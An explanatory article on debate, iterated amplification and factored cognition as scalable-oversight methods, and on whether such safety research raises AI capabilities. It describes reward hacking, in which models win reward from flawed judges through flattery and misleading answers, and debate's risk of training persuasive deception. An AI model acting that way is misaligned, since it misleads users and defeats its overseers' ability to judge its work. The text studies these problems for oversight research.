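# Capability externalities of AI debate and iterated amplification research

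## Debate, iterated amplification and capability externalities explained

Debate, iterated amplification and factored cognition are related proposals for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI and at Ought, a research non-profit, set them out in 2018, and they belong to a field now called scalable oversight. They are meant to improve safety, because a developer who cannot tell good work from bad may end up training a system to do work that only looks good. But a method that lets people train AI systems on harder tasks may also make those systems better at those tasks. An increase in general AI capability that results from safety research is called a capability externality.

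### The oversight problem

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, imagine a proof that is thousands of pages long and uses mathematics its reader has never met. If an AI system wrote it, how would that reader decide whether to accept it? Reading every page would take too long, and most of the definitions would mean nothing anyway. (A computer can check a proof that someone has written in a formal language, but few kinds of work come in such a form.)

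Programmers already face a milder version of this problem. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% felt very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Reviewing code is difficult because the reviewer has to reconstruct reasoning that the author worked out while writing it. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more effort than writing it.

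This matters for training as well as for using the finished system. Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The result therefore depends on how answers are scored. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether each answer is correct, for instance by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with an answer key. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model judges the answer, and its verdict is the reward. People can judge answers too, but their time is expensive.

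Any judge makes mistakes, and training tends to produce models that exploit them. Earning high reward this way, instead of by doing the task well, is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the habits that judges wrongly reward. Their team at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, and kept the answer key aside to check accuracy. When the judge alone supplied the reward, the reward kept rising after the share of correct answers had begun to fall.

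Most useful work has no answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria, so no program can check them. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down the rule. Deciding what a body of research implies is also fuzzy, but people make systematic mistakes when judging it, so collecting more human ratings would only teach the model the same mistakes. Scalable oversight is aimed at tasks like this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

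### Debate

Debate is a training game in which AI systems argue before a judge, whose verdict sets their reward. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, two copies of a model receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, a person or a model trained to imitate one, reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater earns reward by exposing the other's errors.

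Their example is choosing where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know about passports at the start, because the debaters had a reason to bring them up. For the thousand-page proof, one debater might claim that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other defends that lemma, and the argument narrows to one inference that the judge can check, perhaps without knowing what all the words mean. If the challenge fails, the challenger cannot switch to another page, because they claimed that this was the *first* mistake.

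A short debate can settle a question whose full answer is enormous, as counting prime numbers shows. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. The opponent points to that half, the first debater splits it again, and so on down to a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and test whether that number is prime. An honest debater can defend the counts on any path the opponent picks, so checking one path gives the judge evidence about the whole range.

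Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Let H be a judge that can quickly decide simple statements, and q a question. A single model seeking approval must find an answer x that the judge accepts, written ∃x H(q, x), and the problems it can solve this way form the class NP. With an opponent, the answer must also hold up against every reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the game can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no errors. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy, and their practical case rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which has to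 be tested by experiment. In their small first experiment, two agents argued over images of handwritten digits before an image classifier that was shown only six pixels, and the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Recent experiments often give the two sides different roles. In the setup of Kenton and colleagues, one model plays both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In either version, debate can be used only during training, so that the trained model answers users' questions without a debate.

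### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification starts with a person who could answer a hard question if they had enough capable help. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. A model trained to imitate people's snap judgements could do no better than those judgements, and waiting to see which system works better would take a decade. The person therefore splits the question into subquestions, such as which design would be more useful and to whom, what each would cost to build and maintain, and what could go wrong. Separate copies of the current model answer these subquestions, splitting them further where needed, and the person weighs the answers and reaches a verdict.

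Call the person H and the model X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the composite of H and several copies of X working together. The composite is slow, but it should do better than X alone, and this makes its answers useful training data. The next step is distillation, which trains X to produce the composite's answer directly, in one pass. The improved X then takes the place of the old one as H's assistant, and the cycle starts again:

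X(n+1) = Distill(Amplify^H(X(n)))

At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H then uses X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. Because human time is scarce, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data. The teamwork can be inefficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only slightly better than one.

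If all goes well, the model X ends up approximating the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of the human expert H. X doesn't keep the team structure after training, and may solve the problem quite differently from H. The training loop closely resembles expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate its own output after search has improved it, but it has no external score, such as the result of a board game. Instead, how H divides the question and weighs the parts implicitly determines what counts as a good answer.

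### Factored cognition

Both schemes rely on the idea that hard thinking can be broken into easy pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* project, which gave the idea its name, introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer, which is enough to look up facts or weigh a few considerations but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. The person may then hand tasks to 100 very fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If each copy also gets 100 assistants, the second level has 10,000 workers. Every worker sees one small task and little or nothing of the whole. Ought asked which problems such an organisation could and could not solve.

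In *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, Harth (2020) states the underlying hypothesis that every question breaks down into easier subquestions whose answers determine the answer to the original. Nobody knows whether this is true in general. If it fails at some level of difficulty, amplification may stall there, because H cannot turn the next harder question into questions that X can already answer. Even if a breakdown exists, H might not be clever enough to find it. Harth sees this possibility as a motivation for debate, where the debaters' job is to find the crucial subquestion.

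Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human participants at OpenAI, explained how debate relates to iterated amplification in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. A question can be broken down into a tree of subquestions. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate the whole tree, in larger and larger portions, while debate follows a single path down the tree to a point that a person can check. Christiano and colleagues also point out that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate a debater with a position to defend answers it.

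If a person can compare two vacation destinations at a time, a debate finds the best of any number of them in two statements, since the opponent will name a better one if it exists. An amplification tree needs more levels as the list grows. But debate rewards its players for convincing someone, so they may make persuasive but wrong arguments. Barnes thought amplification faced this danger too, but had a better chance of escaping it.

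### What counts as a capability externality

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the standard definition of a capability externality. It uses "general capabilities" to mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A chart in the paper plots three models by their scores on a safety measure and their general capabilities. A researcher starts with model A, and models B and C both score higher than A on the safety measure. Model B is no more capable than A, while model C is more capable, and the capability externality is this increase in capability from A to C.

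Hendrycks and Mazeika do not regard capability as bad in itself, but they give two reasons not to simply welcome model C. First, a more intelligent model may avoid more accidents, but it may also do more damage if its aims are wrong or someone misuses it, so its effect on overall safety is mixed. Second, they worry that researchers will take credit for progress that would have happened anyway. More accurate image classifiers, for example, tend to be better at noticing unusual inputs, so someone who merely builds a more accurate classifier will report a better safety score without having made the model safer than it would have been by default. They advise researchers to measure both safety and capability and to look for methods that improve the balance between them.

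Debate and amplification are hard to place on this chart. Both are supposed to produce correct answers to difficult questions, and Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves observe that making a model more truthful can consist partly in making it more accurate, which is a general capability. A successful training run would therefore probably look more like C than B. Part of the capability gain was also intended, so "externality", which suggests an unintended side effect, is the wrong word for that part. Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting a training signal on tasks beyond human judgement. The first was to enable machine learning systems to perform new tasks, and the second was to specify complex goals more faithfully. The designers also wanted safe methods to be competitive with unsafe ones.

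Spillover from this research can take three forms. The most direct is improvement in the trained model itself. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model with debate, its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose from slightly below its judge's score of about 67% to a peak of about 75%. Training with the judge alone peaked at about 73%, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which had access to the answer key, peaked at about 77%. Most of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning itself, and debate added about two percentage points.

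Other developers may also reuse the technique, whatever happens to the original model. By 2022 Ought was teaching people to write task breakdowns as programs called recipes and had released a Python library for building them. Such software, known as a scaffold, splits work into steps, calls a language model repeatedly and combines the results. A company with no interest in oversight can use a scaffold to get better results from a model it already has, without further training.

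Finally, debate training may teach a risky skill, persuasion. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They argued that the opponent is there to expose deception, and that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces systems that fool their reward. A gain in persuasion could easily fail to appear on Hendrycks and Mazeika's chart, because they suggest measuring general capability by such things as image-recognition accuracy and Atari scores, which debate training might not change.

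Any spillover counts only to the extent that it would not have happened anyway. If a commercial laboratory would have built the same scaffold three months later, the safety researchers who built it first have advanced that capability by three months. Hendrycks and Mazeika remark that general capabilities are obviously not a neglected field, and they take this as a reason for safety researchers to leave them to others. The same fact makes any given spillover smaller, since somebody else was probably close behind. Safety benefits need the same discount. *When is AI safety research harmful*, an online essay about safety work in general, argues that highly theoretical research plausibly would not get done otherwise, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual effect.

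## Why these schemes are designed to compete with ordinary training

Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers should leave general capabilities to others. The designers of debate and amplification started from a different worry, that nobody would use a safe system that performed much worse than the alternatives. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both 2018 papers, grants that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, since one can build a spreadsheet instead. The hard part is making AI safe without losing much of what makes it worth building.

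### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

Christiano wants safe training methods to be competitive, meaning that they should yield systems about as capable and cheap as unsafe methods do. If a safe method greatly reduces performance, he argues, a developer who adopts it alone falls behind, and the most powerful systems then come from whoever will accept the greatest risk. Developers could agree to use the safe method together, or governments could make them, but the more performance everyone has to give up, the harder such an agreement is to reach and enforce. It is hardest between countries, because a less careful rival may overtake a country that holds back its own industry.

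This shortfall is usually called the alignment tax. EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. "Aligned" here means, roughly, that the system is trying to do what its users want. The entry credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses. People can find ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading or coordinating developers, or researchers can reduce it. Researchers can reduce it by making existing algorithms easier to align, or by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align so that they catch up with the rest. The second approach would ordinarily be called capability research, even though its purpose is safety.

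Christiano's standard is that the share of resources used to align AI systems should shrink towards zero as the systems become more powerful. A rule such as "never use technique X" fails this standard because nobody can tell in advance how much X will matter.

Christiano hopes that amplification can produce systems that stay aligned and still reach state-of-the-art performance, which simpler methods seem unable to do. A developer can train a model to imitate a human expert, which is fairly safe but leaves the model about as good as the expert. The developer can instead reward the model for results and let it discover strategies no person would have thought of. This may make the model far more capable, but it also increases the danger of reward hacking. Amplification still trains the model by imitation, but gives it something better than a lone expert to imitate.

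Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Amplification looks better on running costs than on training costs. The finished model is an ordinary neural network trained in an unusual way, so it should cost no more to run than any other network of its size, but how expensive the training would be is an open question.

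According to Hubinger, performance depends on the hypothesis Harth described about breaking down questions. If some problems require a flash of insight that no tree of cooperating humans could reproduce, amplification will fail on them. Hubinger also expected imitation of human language to be competitive for general decision-making and similar cognitive work, though not for fine motor control.

### What the PSPACE result establishes

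The PSPACE result for debate matters because how far a safe method can go depends partly on how hard a task people can supervise. The result involves three classes of problems, P, NP and PSPACE. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like n² or n³ with the size n of the problem, and not like 2ⁿ. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer, as with a giant sudoku.

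PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. There is no short solution to check, because a winning plan must include a reply to every move the opponent might make. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

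Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of training a model. For a simple task like picking up a block, a person can give a demonstration for the model to copy. No one can demonstrate a backflip for a robot with an unfamiliar body, but a person can tell a good one from a bad one. In harder cases, a person would miss an answer's flaws unless someone pointed them out, and the objections may also be flawed.

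| Training method | What the judge has to do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Supply the answer | P |
| Reinforcement learning with one model | Check a finished answer | NP |
| Debate with one answer and one reply | Check the answer against the best objection | Σ₂P, two levels above P |
| Debate whose length grows with the question | Judge a long exchange | PSPACE |

The theorem behind the last row is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The short proof uses a textbook result to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating claims: there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂, and so on, until a quick test H of the whole sequence comes out true. One debater chooses the "there is" moves and the other the "for every" moves. The answer to the original problem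 is yes exactly when the first debater can always win.

The halving procedure from the prime-counting example also works for simulations. Suppose the debaters are asked what state a physical system will be in after a billion steps, and anyone can check a single step. The first debater gives the final state and the state halfway through, and the opponent says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about only one step, which the judge checks.

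The theorem can be read as a result about supervision or about problem-solving. A judge who could have answered only problems in P, or checked answers to problems in NP, can now reward the right answers to problems in PSPACE. The judge and the debaters together also form a system that solves problems the judge could not solve alone. In this game the verdict determines the answer, so the judge cannot gain the power to reward correct answers without the combined system gaining the power to find them. Amplification can also be read both ways, and Irving and colleagues point out that it corresponds to another standard definition of PSPACE, in terms of recursion to polynomial depth.

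The combined system is stronger than the judge, but the theorem does not show that it is stronger than the debaters, which it assumes have unlimited computing power from the start. Debate lets a weak judge use that power to get honest answers. Irving and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, that in theory supervision could stop being a limit, leaving only the models' capacity and people's ability to train them. A developer therefore gains capability from the theorem's mechanism only where weak supervision was holding the model back.

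Assuming unlimited computing power also hides the alignment tax. In the simulation game, the honest debater must know the true state at every midpoint the opponent may ask about, which in general requires running the entire simulation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identified this limit in the original framework, where the honest strategy had to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed new protocols in which an honest debater can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

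These protocols also cover systems that behave partly at random, which the original game handled badly. If each step of a simulation involves some chance, a dishonest debater can pick the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable, leaving the opponent no particular step to object to. This was a serious gap because real AI systems often produce their outputs with some randomness. The results make honest debate look more practical in theory, but they don't measure the resources needed to train an actual model.

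### Falling short, matching and exceeding

A scheme's competitiveness is relative to whatever developers would otherwise do, so research on a scheme designed to be competitive does not necessarily advance AI capabilities. Even a very capable scheme may not improve on the most capable system available. The effect depends on how the scheme compares with ordinary training.

Irving and colleagues thought debate might fall short of ordinary training, since a model might need extra capacity to argue for an answer on top of what it needs to know the answer. Debate also requires human judgements, or a model of them, and a rival method might learn complex behaviour much faster in a simulated environment that needs no human input. If so, debate would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. If a leading developer used it anyway, the frontier would advance more slowly, and the capability externality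 would be negative. Irving and colleagues argue that if people can accept a delay, waiting for strong systems trained by debate would still preserve most of the value. Christiano has similarly said that a model trained by amplification might be somewhat behind the best and still be good enough to help people in important ways.

The designers aimed to match the performance of ordinary training. One hope in the debate paper is that at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, the debaters will be about as strong as AI trained with no safety measures. Christiano has similarly described success for amplification as producing aligned systems that look basically the same as the unaligned ones people would have trained anyway. Meeting this goal would, by definition, add nothing to the best available performance.

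A safe method as strong as ordinary training could still speed up the *use* of AI if some developers had been holding powerful systems back because they could not make them safe. The case for competitiveness assumes that developers under pressure would go ahead regardless, in which case the safe method mostly makes the result safer. If many of them would have waited, the method speeds up use more, but the case for demanding full competitiveness is also weaker.

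A scheme clearly advances frontier capabilities only if it supplies a training signal where there was none. There is no answer key for designing a transit system, for example. If debate or amplification could reliably tell better plans from worse ones where human judges fail, developers could train on those judgments and get abilities that ordinary training was not giving them.

Developers can already train models on human ratings of work that has no clear right answer, and this helps until the model learns to please the raters instead of doing the work well. Debate's gain is any further improvement it produces beyond that point. The size of that gain also depends on which ordinary method debate is compared with. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate did better than the judge alone but worse than the answer key.

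There are some reasons to expect debate to do well even where other signals exist. Irving and colleagues note that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that people do too little of it. They also regard AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, as a debate in which the rules of the game act as judge. A novice cannot tell whether one of its moves in Go is good, but can watch two copies play to the end and see which has the higher score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) takes the success of game-playing systems as some evidence that debate might compete with other approaches on a wider range of tasks. This evidence is weak for fuzzy tasks such as planning a transit system, because they lack the kind of error-free judge that AlphaZero had.

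### Can safe amplification compete?

Some readers of Christiano's work doubted that amplification would match ordinary training. They argued this mostly in the comments on Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), which compares amplification with AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that learned Go by imitating the results of its own search. A commenter called Ofer objected that the distillation step, in which the model learns to imitate its amplified self, is not safe if it uses arbitrary supervised learning. A model can give the right answers in training and behave quite differently elsewhere.

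Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed to techniques that Christiano had proposed for this problem, such as searching for inputs that make the model fail or inspecting its internal workings. Ofer accepted that these might make distillation safe, but found it implausible that the result would keep up with the most powerful systems, because other developers could use any model and any search algorithm, while the safe developer could use only those that people had learned to trust. Wei Dai shared the intuition that someone who optimises for efficiency alone will probably get more of it than someone who must also optimise for safety.

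Ofer estimated how much amplification would slow development. If OpenAI, spending $10 million a year, could build artificial general intelligence in X years by going as fast as it could, Ofer gave a 5% chance that it could build an aligned version by amplification within 2X years, a 30% chance within 10X and a 60% chance within 100X. These are one person's guesses, and the budget now looks small. Ofer also assumed that distillation would use only supervised learning plus whatever makes it safe. But the estimates show how far apart informed people were, since Ofer also thought amplification might be the most promising approach available. Ofer concluded that it would probably need help from governance.

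Christiano's views entered the thread mostly through others citing him. Ofer quoted a 2017 post in which Christiano gave the basic strategy a "very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually training safe, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents. Wei Dai cited a later remark that all the techniques for safe distillation felt very difficult, but that none had run into a convincing deal-breaker. In a reply to Ofer, Christiano put the probability that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. Wei Dai asked what "fine" covered and whether the figure was about AI alone, but got no answer there. The figure isn't an estimate that safe amplification will be competitive, because things could also turn out fine for other reasons. In a separate exchange, Christiano conceded that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification in general and more likely to be stable,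 since somebody eventually wins in Go.

Wei Dai went on to argue that the dispute is hard to settle by trying to build a safe, competitive method. If a safe method makes little progress, safety and competitiveness may be incompatible, but the approach may also have been wrong or the researchers may have started too early. Optimists could keep believing in the method until it was too late to prepare anything else.

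*The "AI Debate" Debate*, an online post, argued that if debate could be made free of catastrophic danger, people could simply run it and adjust it until it gave useful answers, or give up. A commenter replied that a scheme like this is unlikely to be safe unless it is roughly competitive, which is almost the reverse of Ofer's view. The commenter reasoned that debate gets its safety from honest answers that can compete with a malicious agent. If the honest answers are too weak for that, the judge is left supervising a much smarter AI system without help. The commenter added that safety without competitiveness matters mainly when one project has a very large lead, because otherwise somebody else's unsafe system will probably do the damage first.

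The post's author answered that the overseer has to keep up only with the system it oversees, not with rival projects. This seems right but incomplete. Two modest debaters of equal strength may keep each other honest even if another laboratory has a better system, so the safety argument doesn't by itself require frontier performance. The commenter responded that developers would then have to hold the overseen system back to stop it from overpowering its overseer, and that nobody had explained how to keep such an arrangement stable.

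Amplification research could advance capabilities even if, as Ofer objected, the safe scheme cannot compete. Ofer compared it partly with a rival who uses the same amplification loop but replaces the safe distillation step with the most capable unrestricted one. That rival would benefit from the amplification research without accepting the safeguards' limits on capability. Debate's main safeguard is harder to remove, because it is the opponent, who also makes the reward more accurate.

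## Amplification and distillation as a self-improvement loop

Ofer's hypothetical rival would keep the amplification loop and drop its safeguards. The rival's gain depends on how much the loop improves on methods developers already have. One such method is expert iteration, which AlphaGo Zero used to learn Go. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero a year before Christiano and colleagues published their amplification paper.

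### Two loops with the same shape

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration, which uses an apprentice and an expert to improve each other. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move without searching. The expert is a slower search program that plays out many continuations before it picks one. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the expert then uses the apprentice's output to decide which continuations to explore. This makes the expert stronger, which gives the apprentice better moves to imitate.

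They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An early apprentice network, trained to imitate a plain search program, won 87 of 162 games against it without doing any search. They then let the search program use the network. This halved the program's speed, but it won 97% of its games against the plain version. A plain version given twice as many search steps would have won only 56%. As training went on, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, the most recent tournament champion available to the public, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move.

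AlphaGo Zero did the same for Go with about 100,000 times as much computation. It began with random play and no human games to learn from. After three days, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0 (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). The right-hand side of this table draws on a comparison with amplification that paulfchristiano published the day after the announcement.

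| | Expert iteration in AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A network that plays Go at random | A model X that answers at random, and a human H |
| 1. Try | The program plays a game against itself | H receives a question Q |
| 2. Improve | At each position the network guides a 1,600-step search, which picks the move | H asks subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H combines the results into an answer A |
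| 3. Distil | The network learns to predict the chosen moves and the winner | X learns to give A as soon as it sees Q |
| 4. Repeat | The improved network guides the next search | The improved X answers the next subquestions |
| What counts as good | Winning under the rules of Go | Whatever H's way of splitting and combining implies |

In the notation used earlier for amplification, X(n+1) = Distill(Amplify^H(X(n))), expert iteration is X(n+1) = Distill(Search(X(n))). Only the middle step differs.

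That step can be simple. *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives the example of a system that cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but can answer how people measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). Someone who asks those three questions in turn can work out that sugar is about six times more soluble. The система and the questioner together have answered a question that the system could not answer alone, and distillation would teach the system to answer it directly.

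How fast either loop improves depends on two quantities that Anthony and colleagues identified for expert iteration: how far the expert outperforms the apprentice, and how much of that gap the apprentice closes in each round. The gap limits progress because an apprentice that only imitates the expert can at best match it. In amplification, if H and ten copies of X barely outperform one X, X can learn little in each round. If distillation loses as much performance as amplification gained, X does not improve.

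A loop that avoided both problems would be a very powerful way to build AI. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Capability amplification*, pointed out that anyone who could efficiently turn a weak policy (a rule for choosing outputs) into a stronger one could start from a network with random weights and repeat the step until the full problem was solved. The essay's requirement is weaker, since the amplified policy can take a day to do what the original does in a second. But safety research is still hard to separate from capability research here, because the amplification step has to make the system more capable for there to be any improvement to distil.

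### Where the training signal comes from

In AlphaGo Zero, search finds moves that lead to more wins, and training makes the network prefer them. Amplification has no comparable score to improve. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that expert iteration "reinforces an existing training signal", while amplification "builds up a training signal from scratch". Christiano and colleagues describe training without such a score as their contribution.

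A score gives the loop accurate feedback even when the model is bad, which is the advantage Christiano conceded to AlphaGo Zero. Two players making random moves still produce a winner, so even the first games provide a useful training signal. AlphaGo Zero also used the score as a safeguard, playing each new expert against the old one and switching only if the new one won. Anthony and colleagues found that they could do without this test in Hex. An amplification team that wanted such a test would need another way to tell whether the new answers were better.

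Without a score, H's skill at dividing questions also limits how much the loop can improve the system. In the appendix to *Capability amplification*, Christiano imagines asking for a very good textbook on general relativity from a team whose members each work for one day and have never learned calculus. Perhaps no member can learn enough in a day to understand the theory. The team would then have to understand it collectively, while its members still wrote correct sentences about it. Christiano calls this a hard problem. AlphaGo Zero has no equivalent limit, because its search can find a winning move that no person would have thought of or could explain.

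The designers left out the score on purpose. Christiano argued that a program searching for ways to achieve some simple goal in the real world would not stay aligned, but that one that merely thought for longer might. Adding a score would probably make amplification a stronger training method. If the score only roughly matched what people want, it would also bring back the reward hacking that amplification was meant to avoid.

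### How errors build up

Adding lists of numbers shows how a score can help the loop. Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly 99% of the time. To add four numbers, H splits the list in half, asks the model to add each pair, and then asks it to add the two results. All three additions must be right, so the answer is right about 97% of the time (0.99³). Distillation then trains the model to add four numbers in one pass. If the model imitates H's team perfectly, it also gets about 97% right.

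For a list of eight, H asks the model for the sums of two lists of four and then adds those. The chance that the answer is correct is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 93%. A list of n numbers takes n − 1 additions, so accuracy is 0.99^(n−1), which comes to 86% for sixteen numbers, 53% for sixty-four and 28% for 128. The model started out unable to add more than two numbers, so the loop has taught it to do more. But its answers become less reliable as the lists get longer, because it learns its team's mistakes along with its correct answers.

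The team could add a program that checks each sum and discards the wrong ones. When the team attempts lists of eight, the checker discards the wrong 7%, and the model trains only on correct sums. If this brings the model's accuracy on lists of eight back up to 99%, the team can add sixteen numbers using two sums from the model, each 99% reliable, and one more addition. It then succeeds about 97% of the time instead of 86%. The checker filters the data again, and the next doubling also starts from 99%, so errors no longer accumulate from one round to the next.

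A checker also helps when most attempts fail. If the team sums a list of 128 numbers correctly only 28% of the time, five independent tries will include at least one correct sum about 81% of the time, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, nobody knows which of the five to keep, and about 72% of the training examples are wrong. The checker cannot help if the model never succeeds, because there are no correct answers to pass on.

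The example is simplified in assuming that mistakes are independent and that distillation copies the team exactly. Weaker substitutes for a checker also exist, such as adding the numbers in two different orders and discarding the result if the two sums differ. This catches random slips but not a mistake the model makes every time. More accurate models can also go further before they need checking. With 99.9% accuracy on each addition, the unchecked loop would still be about 94% accurate at sixty-four numbers.

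Addition is an easy case because a calculator can check the sums. The same loop works for programs that must pass tests and for mathematics problems with an answer key. It doesn't work for tasks like choosing between two transit plans, which are the kind Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial problems with known solutions to see whether a model would learn the solutions without being shown them. In one, 64 items are repeatedly shuffled in the same way, and the task is to predict where an item will be after a given number of shuffles. To find out where an item goes after twelve shuffles, H asks where it goes after six, and then where an item in that position goes after six more. The other problems included finding the shortest route through a network of one-way links and working out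 the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables.

A short program took the place of the human H. It split each question into parts and combined the answers, and it could look up simple facts, such as where one shuffle sends an item. The model X, a small Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), had to answer everything harder. As in the general scheme, a second network learned to imitate H. The researchers began with small versions of each problem, such as ones with 8 items, and raised the difficulty whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

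The baseline was the same kind of model trained directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems with "at worst a modest slowdown". It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce its own training answers. According to OpenAI's summary, the goal was to match ordinary training with less information, not to surpass it.

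The errors followed the same pattern as in the adding example. X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate on each harder level of question than X was on the level below. But accuracy on the easiest levels quickly approached 100%, so little error carried upward over the five or so levels in these problems. As a crude check, H also returned a question mark instead of guessing when the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive.

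The most interesting result for capabilities may be that amplification needed far less supervision than direct training. Direct training took tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the problem, because learning how to split a question is easier than learning how to answer it. Christiano and colleagues expected this advantage to carry over to realistic tasks, although these would need many more examples. If so, training a model on difficult work could take much less expert time.

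The experiments give little evidence that they could. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can break down interesting real problems. The questions were also unusually well suited to the method, because the training set already covered every subquestion that H would ask. A team working on transit design would have to build such a set. The models gained only abilities that a programmer could have coded in an afternoon, so the direct capability externality was negligible. The experiments did offer other developers a technique that might work elsewhere.

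*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes amplification as "one path to strongly superhuman capabilities", either by speeding up safe AI systems or by organising many copies of them into a bureaucracy. It also treats amplification as a possible argument for safety, because a trusted system may remain trustworthy if it becomes more capable in small steps and is checked at each one. The paper adds that nobody had yet scrutinised such arguments empirically.

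### Language models that learn from their own answers

Meanwhile, researchers had begun training language models in loops that do use a checker. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a model that could write out its reasoning after seeing a few examples, though often badly. They had it reason through thousands of questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, and trained the original model on it. The improved model then attempted the questions again. Longer reasoning corresponds to AlphaGo Zero's search, and the answer key to the rules of Go.

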